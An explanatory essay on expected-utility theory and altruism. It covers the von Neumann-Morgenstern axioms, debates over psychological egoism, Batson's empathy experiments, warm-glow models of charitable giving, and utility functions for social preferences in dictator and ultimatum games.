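# Altruism and non-instrumental motives in expected-utility models, and when agents can usefully be modelled as utility maximisers

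## What does it mean to maximise expected utility?

Expected-utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty. Economists use it to model investors, voters and buyers of insurance, and many philosophers treat it as an account of rational choice. It describes an agent as ranking options by their expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values the agent sets on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A utility maximiser is an agent whose choices fit this description.

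The idea grew out of gambling. Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory* that Pascal and Fermat discussed wagers in letters of 1654, and that Pascal took money as the quantity to average. Nicolas Bernoulli later devised a game that posed a problem for this rule. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. The average payout is infinite because each term in the sum ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 and so on adds a dollar, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utility instead of money, because an extra dollar seems to matter less to someone who already has many.

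Whether expected-utility theory can account for people who give to strangers or keep a promise to their own disadvantage depends on what utility is. If utility is the agent's own pleasure, the theory can account for little of this behaviour. Economists and decision theorists now commonly hold that utility is not something people seek.

### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, taking into account everything the agent cares about. A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means the agent is indifferent between them, finding them exactly equally good.

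An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to include whatever matters to the agent. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" as such, because which he prefers depends on the hour, the weather and the food. An outcome therefore covers more than a payoff, which is the money or goods a person receives, and can include how other people fare.

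A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. For example, moving onto a boat that might not be seaworthy is a lottery. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the numbers represent the agent's preferences.

When outcomes are certain, any numbers that put the alternatives in the right order can serve as utilities. Hausman imagines someone listing the alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line, and then numbering the lines in any way that increases up the page. The order is not enough for gambles, because whether a chance of the best outcome is worth the risk of the worst depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value.

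An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to find out. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1; these two numbers are a free choice, like the fixed points of a thermometer. Now offer the traveller either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. When p is close to 0 the traveller takes Bangkok, and when it is close to 1 the traveller takes the lottery. Somewhere in between, the two are equally good. Suppose that happens at p = ¾. Then

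u(Bangkok) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75.

Had the traveller been indifferent at p = 0.1, Bangkok would have counted as only slightly better than Amsterdam.

We can use that one number to rank gambles the traveller has never been asked about. Suppose gamble G gives a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, and gamble H gives a 90% chance of Bangkok and a 10% chance of Amsterdam.

EU(G) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

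EU(H) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.675

The traveller should slightly prefer G, even though it carries three times the risk of ending up in Amsterdam. That prediction holds only if the traveller's preferences are consistent in a particular way.

### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions, or axioms, that preferences among lotteries must meet to be coherent. Below, A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

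- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can rank any two options or finds them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The ranking never runs in a circle.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some gamble between the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. A preference between two options survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

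Continuity rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them is small enough to accept. Many people feel that they would never risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death.

A coin flip can illustrate independence. Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and a travel agent offers two deals: Bangkok on heads and Cardiff on tails, or Amsterdam on heads and Cardiff on tails. The deals differ only on heads, where the traveller prefers Bangkok, so independence requires the traveller to prefer the first deal.

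The holiday example used both conditions. Continuity guaranteed that the traveller had a point of indifference. Independence allows a ¾ chance of Cardiff to replace Bangkok inside gamble H, since the traveller finds the two exactly as good. Gamble H then amounts to a 67.5% chance of Cardiff and a 32.5% chance of Amsterdam. (This step also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries like a simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.) Now G and H differ only in the chance of the best outcome, 70% against 67.5%, so the traveller prefers G. A proof of the general result can likewise replace each intermediate outcome with the equally good gamble between best and worst, then compare the lotteries by their chance of the best outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, an outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in its equivalent gamble.

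The theorem runs in both directions. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ) for a lottery that gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Conversely, if some function u ranks an agent's lotteries in this way, the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms. The converse is the easy half. Numbers always stand in a complete and transitive order. A weighted average of a high and a low number can hit any value in between, which gives continuity. And mixing two lotteries with the same C adds the same amount, (1 − p) × EU(C), to both sides of the comparison, so it cannot reverse the order.

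Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Ten years later the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Neither theorem shows that anyone calculates expected utilities. Thoma points out that an agent who obeys the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but that other descriptions may fit the same agent. Whether a rational agent must obey the axioms is a separate dispute.

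### How much the numbers mean

The 0 and the 1 in the holiday example were arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok, which is three quarters of the way up the scale, gets 4. Each new utility is u′ = 4u + 1, where u is the old one. Gamble G still has the higher expected utility, at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, compared with 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 for gamble H.

In general, replacing u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, changes every expected utility from EU to a × EU + b, because the probabilities add up to one. The order of the lotteries therefore stays the same. Only changes of this kind, called positive affine transformations, are guaranteed to preserve that order. For example, if Amsterdam stays at 0 and Cardiff at 1 but Bangkok moves up to 0.9, the three cities keep their order, but gamble H now has an expected utility of 0.81 and overtakes G. The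 new utilities therefore represent a traveller with different preferences.

So the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another. Ratios between differences in utility are still meaningful. On either scale, the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff is a third of the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok.

The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers might both be indifferent at ¾ even though the cities range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Adding one person's utility to another's requires a further assumption to put the two on a common scale.

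### Three meanings of "utility"

For Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, utility meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Quiggin (2002), in *Utility*, notes that economists rarely used the concept until the "marginalist" writers of the nineteenth century, such as William Stanley Jevons. Jevons explained market prices by marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of a good, and still understood that gain as happiness. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls this view the happiness theory of utility.

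What Harsanyi calls preference theory replaced the older view of utility as pleasure or happiness. It began with Vilfredo Pareto and took hold with John Hicks's work of 1939. Economists switched because it let them drop the assumption that people do everything for the sake of pleasure, which had come to look outdated, and because anyone can observe choices, whereas happiness is open only to introspection. By the 1940s the concept of utility seemed unnecessary. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern almost immediately brought back numerical utility for choice under uncertainty. The word "utility" returned without the assumption that people pursue only pleasure, and much of the confusion about selfishness in economics goes back to that.

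In the preference theory, a utility function only represents a person's preferences. Hausman describes utility as an indicator of where an alternative stands in someone's ranking, which nobody wants in the way that people want good health or a faster internet connection. A person who picks a banana over an apple may have various reasons for preferring it, but its higher utility is not one of them, because saying that the banana has more utility only restates that it ranks higher.

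"Utility" can also mean welfare, or how well a person's life goes. Actual preferences are a poor guide to welfare because people make mistakes. Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he falsely believes it works better than medicine A. A model meant to predict what Ron will ask for should use this actual preference. Harsanyi argues that welfare economics and ethics should instead use informed preferences, the ones Ron would have if he knew all the relevant facts. By that standard, Ron is better off with A.

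Whether a parent who gives up a comfortable retirement for a child's sake maximises utility depends on which of the three meanings is used. The parent may get less pleasure from life and, on many views of welfare, may have a worse life. In the bare sense, the parent still maximises utility, provided that the parent ranks the outcome in which the child does well higher. Thoma and Harsanyi both reject the pleasure reading partly because it leaves no room for rational or genuine altruism.

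Some philosophers hold that utility is psychologically real but is not pleasure. Richard Jeffrey took it to measure how strongly an agent desires something, and a person can strongly desire somebody else's happiness. Others, whom Thoma calls constructivists, treat utility as nothing more than a representation of the agent's preferences. Thoma counts James Dreier among them. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, begins by observing that neither "utility" nor "preference" has one agreed meaning, and that the right meaning depends on the use. For example, someone predicting how corporations behave might let utility stand for profit.

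Under constructivism, the instruction "maximise expected utility" amounts to "have preferences that obey the axioms", because there is no separate quantity to pursue. Thoma explains that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms need only act on them, and that if the preferences violate the axioms, there is no utility function whose expectation the agent could maximise. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes much the same point in discussing how utility is measured. Once utilities are derived from an agent's preferences among lotteries, an agent who always takes the most preferred option maximises expected utility by construction.

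### Preference as attitude and as choice

"Preference" is ambiguous as well. It can mean a mental judgement that one thing is better or more worth choosing than another, or a pattern in what someone chooses. The economist Paul Samuelson developed the behavioural reading in 1938, hoping to rid economics of anything unobservable. If a person's choices are consistent enough (roughly, if someone who picks x when y is available never picks y and rejects x when both are available), an observer can construct a complete and transitive ranking from the choices alone. Economists call this revealed preference.

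Whether a person's preferences are complete depends on which of the two readings we use. A person may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. That person violates completeness if preference is a judgement, but satisfies it almost automatically if preference is a pattern of choice, because anyone who faces the decision will do one thing or the other.

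Hausman argues that economists cannot work with the behavioural reading, which defines preferences by choices. One of his cases is the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, where Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. Eloping with her was still possible, so the behavioural reading implies that he preferred death to eloping. He did not; he took poison because he falsely believed that she was dead. Choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so an observer can infer preferences from choices only by assuming something about beliefs. People also have preferences about matters they never get to choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy cannot choose whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but nobody could predict whether he will propose without knowing that he wants her to accept. Most philosophers agree with Hausman on this, although some, including Thoma, have recently defended revealed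 preference, at least for empirical economics.

The mental reading is more useful for questions about motive, because a single donation to a hospital looks the same whether the donor cares about the patients or about having their own name on its wall.

### Final and instrumental goals

The two donors differ in what they want for its own sake. A final goal, which forum writers often call a "terminal goal", is something an agent wants for itself. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps bring about something else. Ron wants medicine B as a means to recovery. If he learned the medical facts, he would stop wanting B but would still want to recover. Similarly, if the hospital announced that all gifts would be anonymous, the donor who wanted a name on the wall would lose interest in giving.

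In expected-utility theory, an agent's preferences among options depend on what the agent expects each option to lead to and on how the agent ranks those results. Hausman's example is the jump in the price of private-prison shares when Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Investors wanted higher returns, as before, but now expected these shares to provide them. However, a utility function doesn't show which features of an outcome the agent values for their own sake. To find that out, one has to see how the agent's ranking shifts when beliefs or circumstances change.

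The axioms place no limit on what the final goals may be. Hausman imagines Peter, who would rather have a side dish of mouse droppings than one of carrots. Under the theory, that preference is a problem only if Peter also prefers being healthy to being ill. Some philosophers find this too permissive and want to call certain aims irrational even if they are consistent with each other. Others worry that a theory that allows every aim rules out nothing. The axioms also allow concern for other people. For someone who would rather split $10 evenly with a stranger than keep all of it, splitting has a smaller payoff but a higher utility, and choosing it breaks none of the four axioms.

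## Are altruists only seeking their own satisfaction?

Someone who splits $10 with a stranger may not care about the stranger, because splitting the money may just feel better than keeping it. Psychological egoism is the view that everyone's final goals are always benefits to themselves. Hedonists, the best-known egoists, think people have only two final goals, their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain.

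Psychological egoists can accept that people help each other, and that they want to. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Pam rescues Jim from a burning office building. An egoist can agree that Pam wanted Jim to live, but will add that she wanted it as a means to something else, such as feeling like a hero or escaping blame, and that she may not know this. In-Mind's *Altruism* points out that even a soldier who dives on a grenade to save comrades may have wanted to escape guilt, win admiration or earn a reward in an afterlife. An egoist doesn't have to call people selfish either, since someone who takes a well-earned nap that harms nobody is pursuing their own interest without being selfish.

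Egoism is a claim about all final goals, so one exception would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* mentions people who want great works of art to survive, or who want an enemy to suffer. If anyone wants such things for their own sake, egoism is false, even if no one has the altruistic final goal that another person's life go well.

### From "she wanted to" to "she did it for herself"

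One argument for egoism does not depend on evidence about particular people. Suppose a woman cancels a holiday to nurse a sick neighbour. Nobody forced her, so she acted on her own desires and did what she most wanted, all things considered. People who do what they most want satisfy their desires, so she was seeking her own satisfaction. The argument is also easy to make in economic terms. She chose the option with the highest utility for her, so she was promoting her own utility.

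The argument infers what a desire is for from whose desire it is. The philosopher C. D. Broad replied that every impulse belongs to a self, but its object need not be that self's happiness. The woman's desire is hers in the same way her beliefs are, and both can be about her neighbour.

"Satisfaction" also changes its meaning partway through. In one sense, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens. If the neighbour recovers, the woman's desire for that recovery is satisfied in this sense even if she has moved abroad and never hears of it. In everyday speech, satisfaction is a pleasant feeling. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished wanting something to happen from wanting the pleasant feeling, and imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in a cathedral and provides for it in his will. He will be dead by then, so he cannot want the party in order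 to enjoy watching it.

The woman may well feel pleased when her neighbour recovers, but a feeling that follows an action need not be its purpose. Abraham Lincoln was supposedly defending egoism in conversation when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. He said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. But leaving them would probably not have troubled him unless he already cared what happened to them.

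Joseph Butler, an English bishop, had turned this thought into an argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He observed that eating food gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone because people have an appetite for food but not for stones. The pleasure of getting something depends on having wanted it, so people must want things other than pleasure. A runner who finishes second, for instance, is delighted if she hoped to place in the top three and disappointed if she cared only about winning.

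In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that Butler had not settled the matter, although many philosophers thought he had. Even if the pleasure of eating depends on a desire for food, a person might want food only because they want pleasure and expect food to provide it. Butler showed that people want food, but not that they want it for its own sake. He did undermine a popular argument for egoism, because the pleasure that follows a kind act doesn't show that the person acted for the sake of that pleasure.

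The philosopher Joel Feinberg raised another objection to egoism in an essay that grew out of materials he wrote for students in 1958. If people desire only satisfaction, we can ask what would satisfy them. If the answer is "getting what they desire", and all they desire is satisfaction, we never find out what anyone wants. A hedonist can stop the regress by saying that satisfaction means pleasure, but that is a substantive claim about psychology and does not follow from the fact that people act on their own desires.

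Feinberg also argued that if egoists would count no conceivable act as unselfish, they have only redefined the word "selfish". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a final goal other than one's own benefit would be a counterexample to egoism, even though such a goal is hard to detect. In another argument, Feinberg describes Jones, who cares only about his own well-being and ends up friendless and unhappy. This is a good reason not to live like Jones, but it is no evidence that people have other motives, because egoists are describing how people are, and egoistic people might well be unhappy.

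### Hidden motives and learned rewards

The philosophical arguments neither prove nor refute egoism. David Hume thought the burden of proof lay with the egoists. He asked what self-interest could motivate a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies. An egoist can answer that she nursed the child because she could not bear to watch it suffer. Even if she sincerely denied this, her denial would be weak evidence, because psychologists have found that people often cannot report their own motives accurately. For the same reason, it is weak evidence for egoism when someone looks inward and finds only self-interest.

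Some egoists argue from how people acquire motives. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote drew on behaviourist psychology, according to which people start with a few basic drives, such as hunger and thirst, and pick up other motives through reward, as when a child who gets praise and sweets for sharing comes to want to share. Slote added that, on this theory, the wish to help others dies out once the rewards stop, which suggests that it was only a means to getting them.

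But how a desire arose does not determine what it is for. William James compared this to a steamship, which burns coal on every voyage but does not sail in order to burn it. Even if the wish to share dies out without praise, praise may not have been its goal. Someone who shares only to get praise should stop on learning that no more is coming. If the wish instead outlasts that news and fades only after many unrewarded occasions, then praise helped sustain the wish but was not its goal.

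The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, without prompting or reward, even if they have to leave a new toy. This weakens the explanation that children help because they have learned to expect rewards, but doesn't disprove it, because they may already have learned that helping wins approval. Research on rats is evidence against the hedonists' view in particular. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues showed that manipulating a rat's brain can change how motivated it is to get something without changing how much it likes the thing.

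Sober and Wilson offer their own argument against hedonism, based on parental care. A parent who cares for a child only for pleasure must keep believing that this will bring more pleasure than the alternatives, and will stop if the belief fails. A parent who simply wants the child to do well needs no such belief. Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection probably favoured the second motive because it produces care more reliably. Critics dispute this, and the argument is at best indirect evidence about what motivates people today.

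### Batson's experiments on empathy

Around 1980 the social psychologist Daniel Batson began trying to separate the motives by experiment. His hypothesis is that empathy for a person in need produces a final goal of benefiting that person, and *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defends it against egoist alternatives. By empathy Batson means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Psychologists already had evidence that people who feel more empathy help more. But egoists could explain this too, because watching someone suffer is unpleasant and helping is one way to end the unpleasantness.

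A person who feels bad at seeing someone suffer can relieve that feeling by leaving as well as by helping. A person who only wants to stop feeling bad should leave when leaving is easy and help when leaving is hard. A person who wants the victim's suffering to end should help in both cases, since leaving does nothing for the victim.

In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was working with the researchers, and the broadcast was a recording. She looked uncomfortable, and explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether they would take Elaine's place. Some students could go home if they refused, whereas others would have to watch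 eight more trials. Because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them, the researchers varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very different.

| Share who agreed to take the shocks | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

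Among students with little empathy, most refused to help when they could leave and most agreed when they could not, as an egoist would expect. Among those with more empathy, an easy escape did not reduce helping. Each of the four groups had only eleven students, but Batson and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments, including some with a different person in need. But when they warned students that the shocks would be clearly painful, even those who reported a good deal of empathy tended to help only if escape was hard. That result is compatible with an altruistic motive that gives way to fear of pain, but it doesn't show that such a motive exists.

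An egoist can object that leaving the room does not end the discomfort of someone who feels real empathy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody expects to stop worrying about their mother's distress by walking away from it. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues therefore varied how easily people expected to forget the victim. People with more empathy helped more, even when they expected to forget fairly easily.

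Fear of disapproval did not explain the results either. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, asking half to imagine her feelings and half to read objectively. The researchers then invited the students to spend time with her. Some students believed that nobody, including Janet, would know if they declined. Those who had imagined her feelings offered more time, even when they believed a refusal would stay secret. However, the experiments do not exclude the possibility that some students feared divine punishment for declining.

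### Helping oneself in another person

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues objected to Batson's habit of testing selfish motives one at a time, each in its own setting. Guilt might drive helping in one situation and sadness in another, so ruling out guilt in the first provides little evidence about egoism as a whole. They also proposed a new rival explanation, which they called oneness. People who take another person's perspective may come to see part of themselves in that person, so by helping they partly help themselves.

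To measure oneness, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to choose the pair of overlapping circles that best represented their relationship with someone, and to rate how much they would use the word "we" to describe it. In one study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They then chose one of seven levels of help, ranging from nothing, to an apartment guide or a few hours of driving around, to more demanding offers. In all three studies, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers accounted for oneness.

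The students in that study only said what they would do. Batson's group also found faults in the method, ran two experiments designed to avoid them, and found that empathy did make a difference. In *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues replied that a proper test must measure the non-altruistic explanations reliably and then check whether empathy still predicts helping after accounting for them.

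Even if Cialdini and colleagues are right that oneness causes people to help, it probably does not make their helping selfish. A woman of 30 who saves for her life at 70 is looking after herself, because she and the old woman are the same person. But a woman who picks two heavily overlapping circles to represent herself and her sister does not believe that she is her sister. She feels close to her sister, and wanting good things for people one feels close to is an ordinary case of altruism.

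The link between empathy and helping seems solid. William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in 2018 in a preregistered online study with 680 participants, many more than the earlier experiments had. It is less certain what empathic people ultimately want. In the situations that Batson and Stocks studied, the experiments make it unlikely that people help in order to escape discomfort. But people might also help to uphold a principle of fairness or obey a cultural norm, and Batson did not design his experiments to exclude that. If people do have such motives, egoism is false, but the motives are not altruistic either.

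### The warm-glow model

Economists have tried to infer donors' motives from how they respond to other people's gifts. Let x be the amount a donor spends on themselves, g the donor's own gift, and G the total that the charity receives from everyone, including g. In the pure altruism model, the donor's utility function is u(x, G), so a dollar from somebody else is as good as a dollar from the donor. In 1989 James Andreoni proposed u(x, G, g) instead, in which the gift counts once because it adds to the total and again because the donor is the one giving it. He called this second benefit warm glow.

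The two functions lead to different predictions about what happens when a government taxes donors and passes the money to their charity. Take a donor with $42 and a charity with no other income, and suppose that

u(x, G) = ln x + ln G,

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A small extra amount adds utility at the rate 1/x if the donor spends it and 1/G if the charity gets it. The donor does best when these are equal, at x = G = 21, and so gives $21.

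Now the government takes $10 from the donor and grants it to the charity. The donor has $32 and the charity has $10, which leaves the same $42 to divide between x and G. The best division is still $21 each, and the donor reaches it by giving $11, so the gift has fallen by the amount of the grant.

The result does not depend on the logarithms. If w is the donor's income and G₀ is what the charity gets from others, then x + g = w and G = g + G₀, so

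x + G = w + G₀.

A tax of t lowers w by t, and the grant raises G₀ by t. The sum w + G₀ is unchanged, so the donor wants the same x and G as before and cuts g by t to get them. This requires only that the donor was already giving at least t.

With warm glow, the function might be

u(x, G, g) = ln x + ln G + ln g.

The donor now does best where 1/x = 1/G + 1/g. Before the tax, the donor spends $14 and gives $28 (1/14 = 1/28 + 1/28). After the tax, the donor spends $12 and gives $20, which brings the charity's total to $30 (1/12 = 1/30 + 1/20). The gift falls by only $8, leaving the charity $2 better off, because a dollar of tax helps the charity as much as a donated dollar but gives the donor no warm glow.

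### How much do grants displace gifts?

Economists have often taken incomplete displacement as evidence of warm glow. Gary Bolton and Elena Katok had people divide money with a recipient. In one version the giver started with $18 and the recipient with $2; in the other they started with $15 and $5. Pure altruists would transfer $3 less in the second version, but the actual reduction was about 74% of that. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) lists other laboratory estimates, including 72% from Andreoni and 90% from a later group. One team that repeated Andreoni's experiment found complete displacement. Another found none or complete displacement, depending on how they described the tax to participants.

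Estimates from outside the laboratory vary even more. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in private gifts in experiments, but 6 cents more in other studies. Field data also reflect the choices of both donors and charities. In a 2011 study of more than 8,000 charities, Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated displacement at about 75%, but they attributed nearly all of it to charities cutting back their fundraising after receiving a grant, so the estimate is weak evidence about why donors give.

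Even a clean laboratory measurement of displacement can mislead, because donors with different motives can have the same displacement rate. The warm-glow donor above gave $8 less after a $10 tax. A donor with the utility function 0.2 ln x + 0.8 ln g, who cares nothing for the charity's total, always gives 80% of their income and so also gives $8 less after losing $10. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues therefore measured displacement at both a low and a high level of funding from others. If donors care about the recipient and also enjoy the warm glow of giving, displacement should shrink as funding grows, because extra help for the recipient matters less and less while the warm glow remains.

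In one experiment, each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh was paired with a child whose home had just had a serious fire. The student could give any part of $40 or $46 towards books for that child. A foundation also gave a fixed sum, and the students knew that nobody else was buying the child books. When the foundation's contribution rose from $4 to $10 and the student's own money fell by the same $6, gifts fell by 94 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation, which is not statistically distinguishable from a full dollar. When the contribution rose from $28 to $34, gifts fell by only 77 cents per extra dollar. Adjusting for students who gave all or nothing raised the estimates to 97 and 82 cents. A mixture of motives would produce this difference between the two estimates, although the evidence for the difference is moderate (p = 0.07).

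Students also gave less when the foundation gave more and their own money stayed the same, by about 64 cents for each extra dollar the foundation gave at the low level. Someone who cared only about their own act of giving would have had no reason to do this. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then fitted a utility function like the ones above to the whole group's choices, and estimated a weight of 0.594 on the child's total and 0.021 on the student's own gift. When they fitted each student separately, they classified 37 as pure altruists, 33 as a mixture and 8 as caring only about warm glow; the other 7 made choices too extreme to classify. Concern for the total therefore dominated in this setting, but a child who has just lost a home is an unusually moving cause, and the exact weights depend on the form of the function.

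### Why the theory fits either answer

"Warm glow" can cover different motives. One donor may enjoy giving, while another gives to avoid feeling guilty. Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, distinguish donors by the options they would like to have. A donor who enjoys giving freely wants the option of keeping the money, even with no intention of using it, because forced giving brings no glow. A donor who gives out of guilt would rather not have the option of giving at all. A pure altruist, who might give the same amount as the other two, cares only about who ends up with what and is therefore indifferent to options that nobody will take.

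The economists' "pure altruism" does not rule out egoism either. A donor's utility may depend on G because the donor wants children to have books, or because the donor enjoys the thought that they have them. The second donor is a hedonist, but would respond to taxes and grants exactly as an altruist would, as long as the donor's beliefs about G stay accurate.

Expected-utility theory can represent both selfish and altruistic motives, because it places no limit on final goals. A student in Batson's experiment who cares only about her own comfort might assign a utility of 0 to leaving, −6 to taking the shocks and −10 to watching Elaine. She leaves if she can, and otherwise takes the shocks. A student who cares about Elaine might assign −6 to taking the shocks and −10 to any outcome in which Elaine goes on suffering, whether or not she has to watch. She takes the shocks even if she can leave.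 If she learned that Elaine's shocks had an even chance of stopping anyway, and valued that outcome at 0, leaving would have an expected utility of −5 and she would leave.

Both students maximise expected utility, so we cannot identify the altruist from that alone. When escape is hard, they even make the same choice. Batson could hope to tell them apart only by adding an option that would relieve the student but not Elaine. Similarly, to tell the altruistic donor from the one who enjoys the thought of helping, we would need to offer each a choice between an option that really benefits someone else and one that only gives the donor a comforting belief that it does.

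## How can concern for others be written as a utility function?

Economists usually start with the dictator game, an experiment in which the dictator divides some money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Let m be the amount the dictator keeps and y the amount the stranger receives. A selfish dictator has the utility function u = m. A dictator has social preferences if, for a given m, changes in y affect u.

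That definition allows almost any pattern of giving, so economists have proposed particular functions, which lead to different predictions. To compare them, suppose the dictator has $12. In the plain version of the game, the stranger receives one dollar for each dollar the dictator gives. In the doubled version, the experimenter adds a second dollar to each one given.

### Adding up payoffs or protecting the smaller one

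The simplest function is a weighted sum,

u = (1 − w)m + wy,

where w is the weight on the stranger's money. A selfish dictator has w = 0, and a dictator with w = ½ cares only about the total. Suppose w = 0.4. In the plain version, giving a dollar costs the dictator 0.6 units of utility and gains 0.4, so the dictator keeps everything. In the doubled version it still costs 0.6 but gains 0.8, so the dictator gives away all $12 and the stranger gets $24. Every dollar has the same costs and benefits as the one before, so this dictator never has a reason to stop halfway.

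A dictator who always splits equally might instead have the function

u = min(m, y),

which is the smaller of the two payoffs. Economists call this a Leontief function, after the economist Wassily Leontief. Some call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted societies to give priority to their worst-off members. This dictator gives $6 in the plain version. In the doubled version the dictator gives $4, which leaves both people with $8. A person with this function does not object to inequality as such, because $8 each is exactly as good as $8 for one and $20 for the other.

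### Being ahead and being behind

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a function for people who dislike inequality in either direction:

u = m − α max(y − m, 0) − β max(m − y, 0).

Only one of the last two terms can be above zero at a time. The number α measures how much the person minds each dollar they are behind, and β measures how much they mind each dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is at most α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, since someone with β = 1 would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce their lead.

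For someone who is ahead, the function simplifies to (1 − β)m + βy, a weighted sum with w = β. For someone who is behind, it becomes (1 + α)m − αy, so the weight on the other person's money is negative. A dictator with β = 0.4 and α = 0.8 keeps everything in the plain version, like the weighted-sum dictator with w = 0.4. In the doubled version, this dictator gives until both have $8 and then stops, because giving more would cost money and put the dictator behind.

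The negative weight can explain behaviour in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a division of money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. In experiments, most proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the total, and responders often reject low offers. A responder with α = 0.8 who is offered $2 out of $12 gets a utility of 2 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.4 from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so they reject the offer. The weighted-sum and Leontief functions cannot explain this, because under both, any responder would prefer getting $2 while the proposer gets $10 to both getting nothing.

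Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), suspected that responders reject low offers mainly to punish the proposer. They used the weighted sum again, but let the weight depend on the situation:

- w = ρ if the person is ahead, and w = σ if the person is behind;
- both weights fall by θ if the other person has behaved badly.

With ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0, this is Fehr and Schmidt's function. But Charness and Rabin thought σ is usually positive but no larger than ρ. People with these values want everyone to have more and care most about whoever has least.

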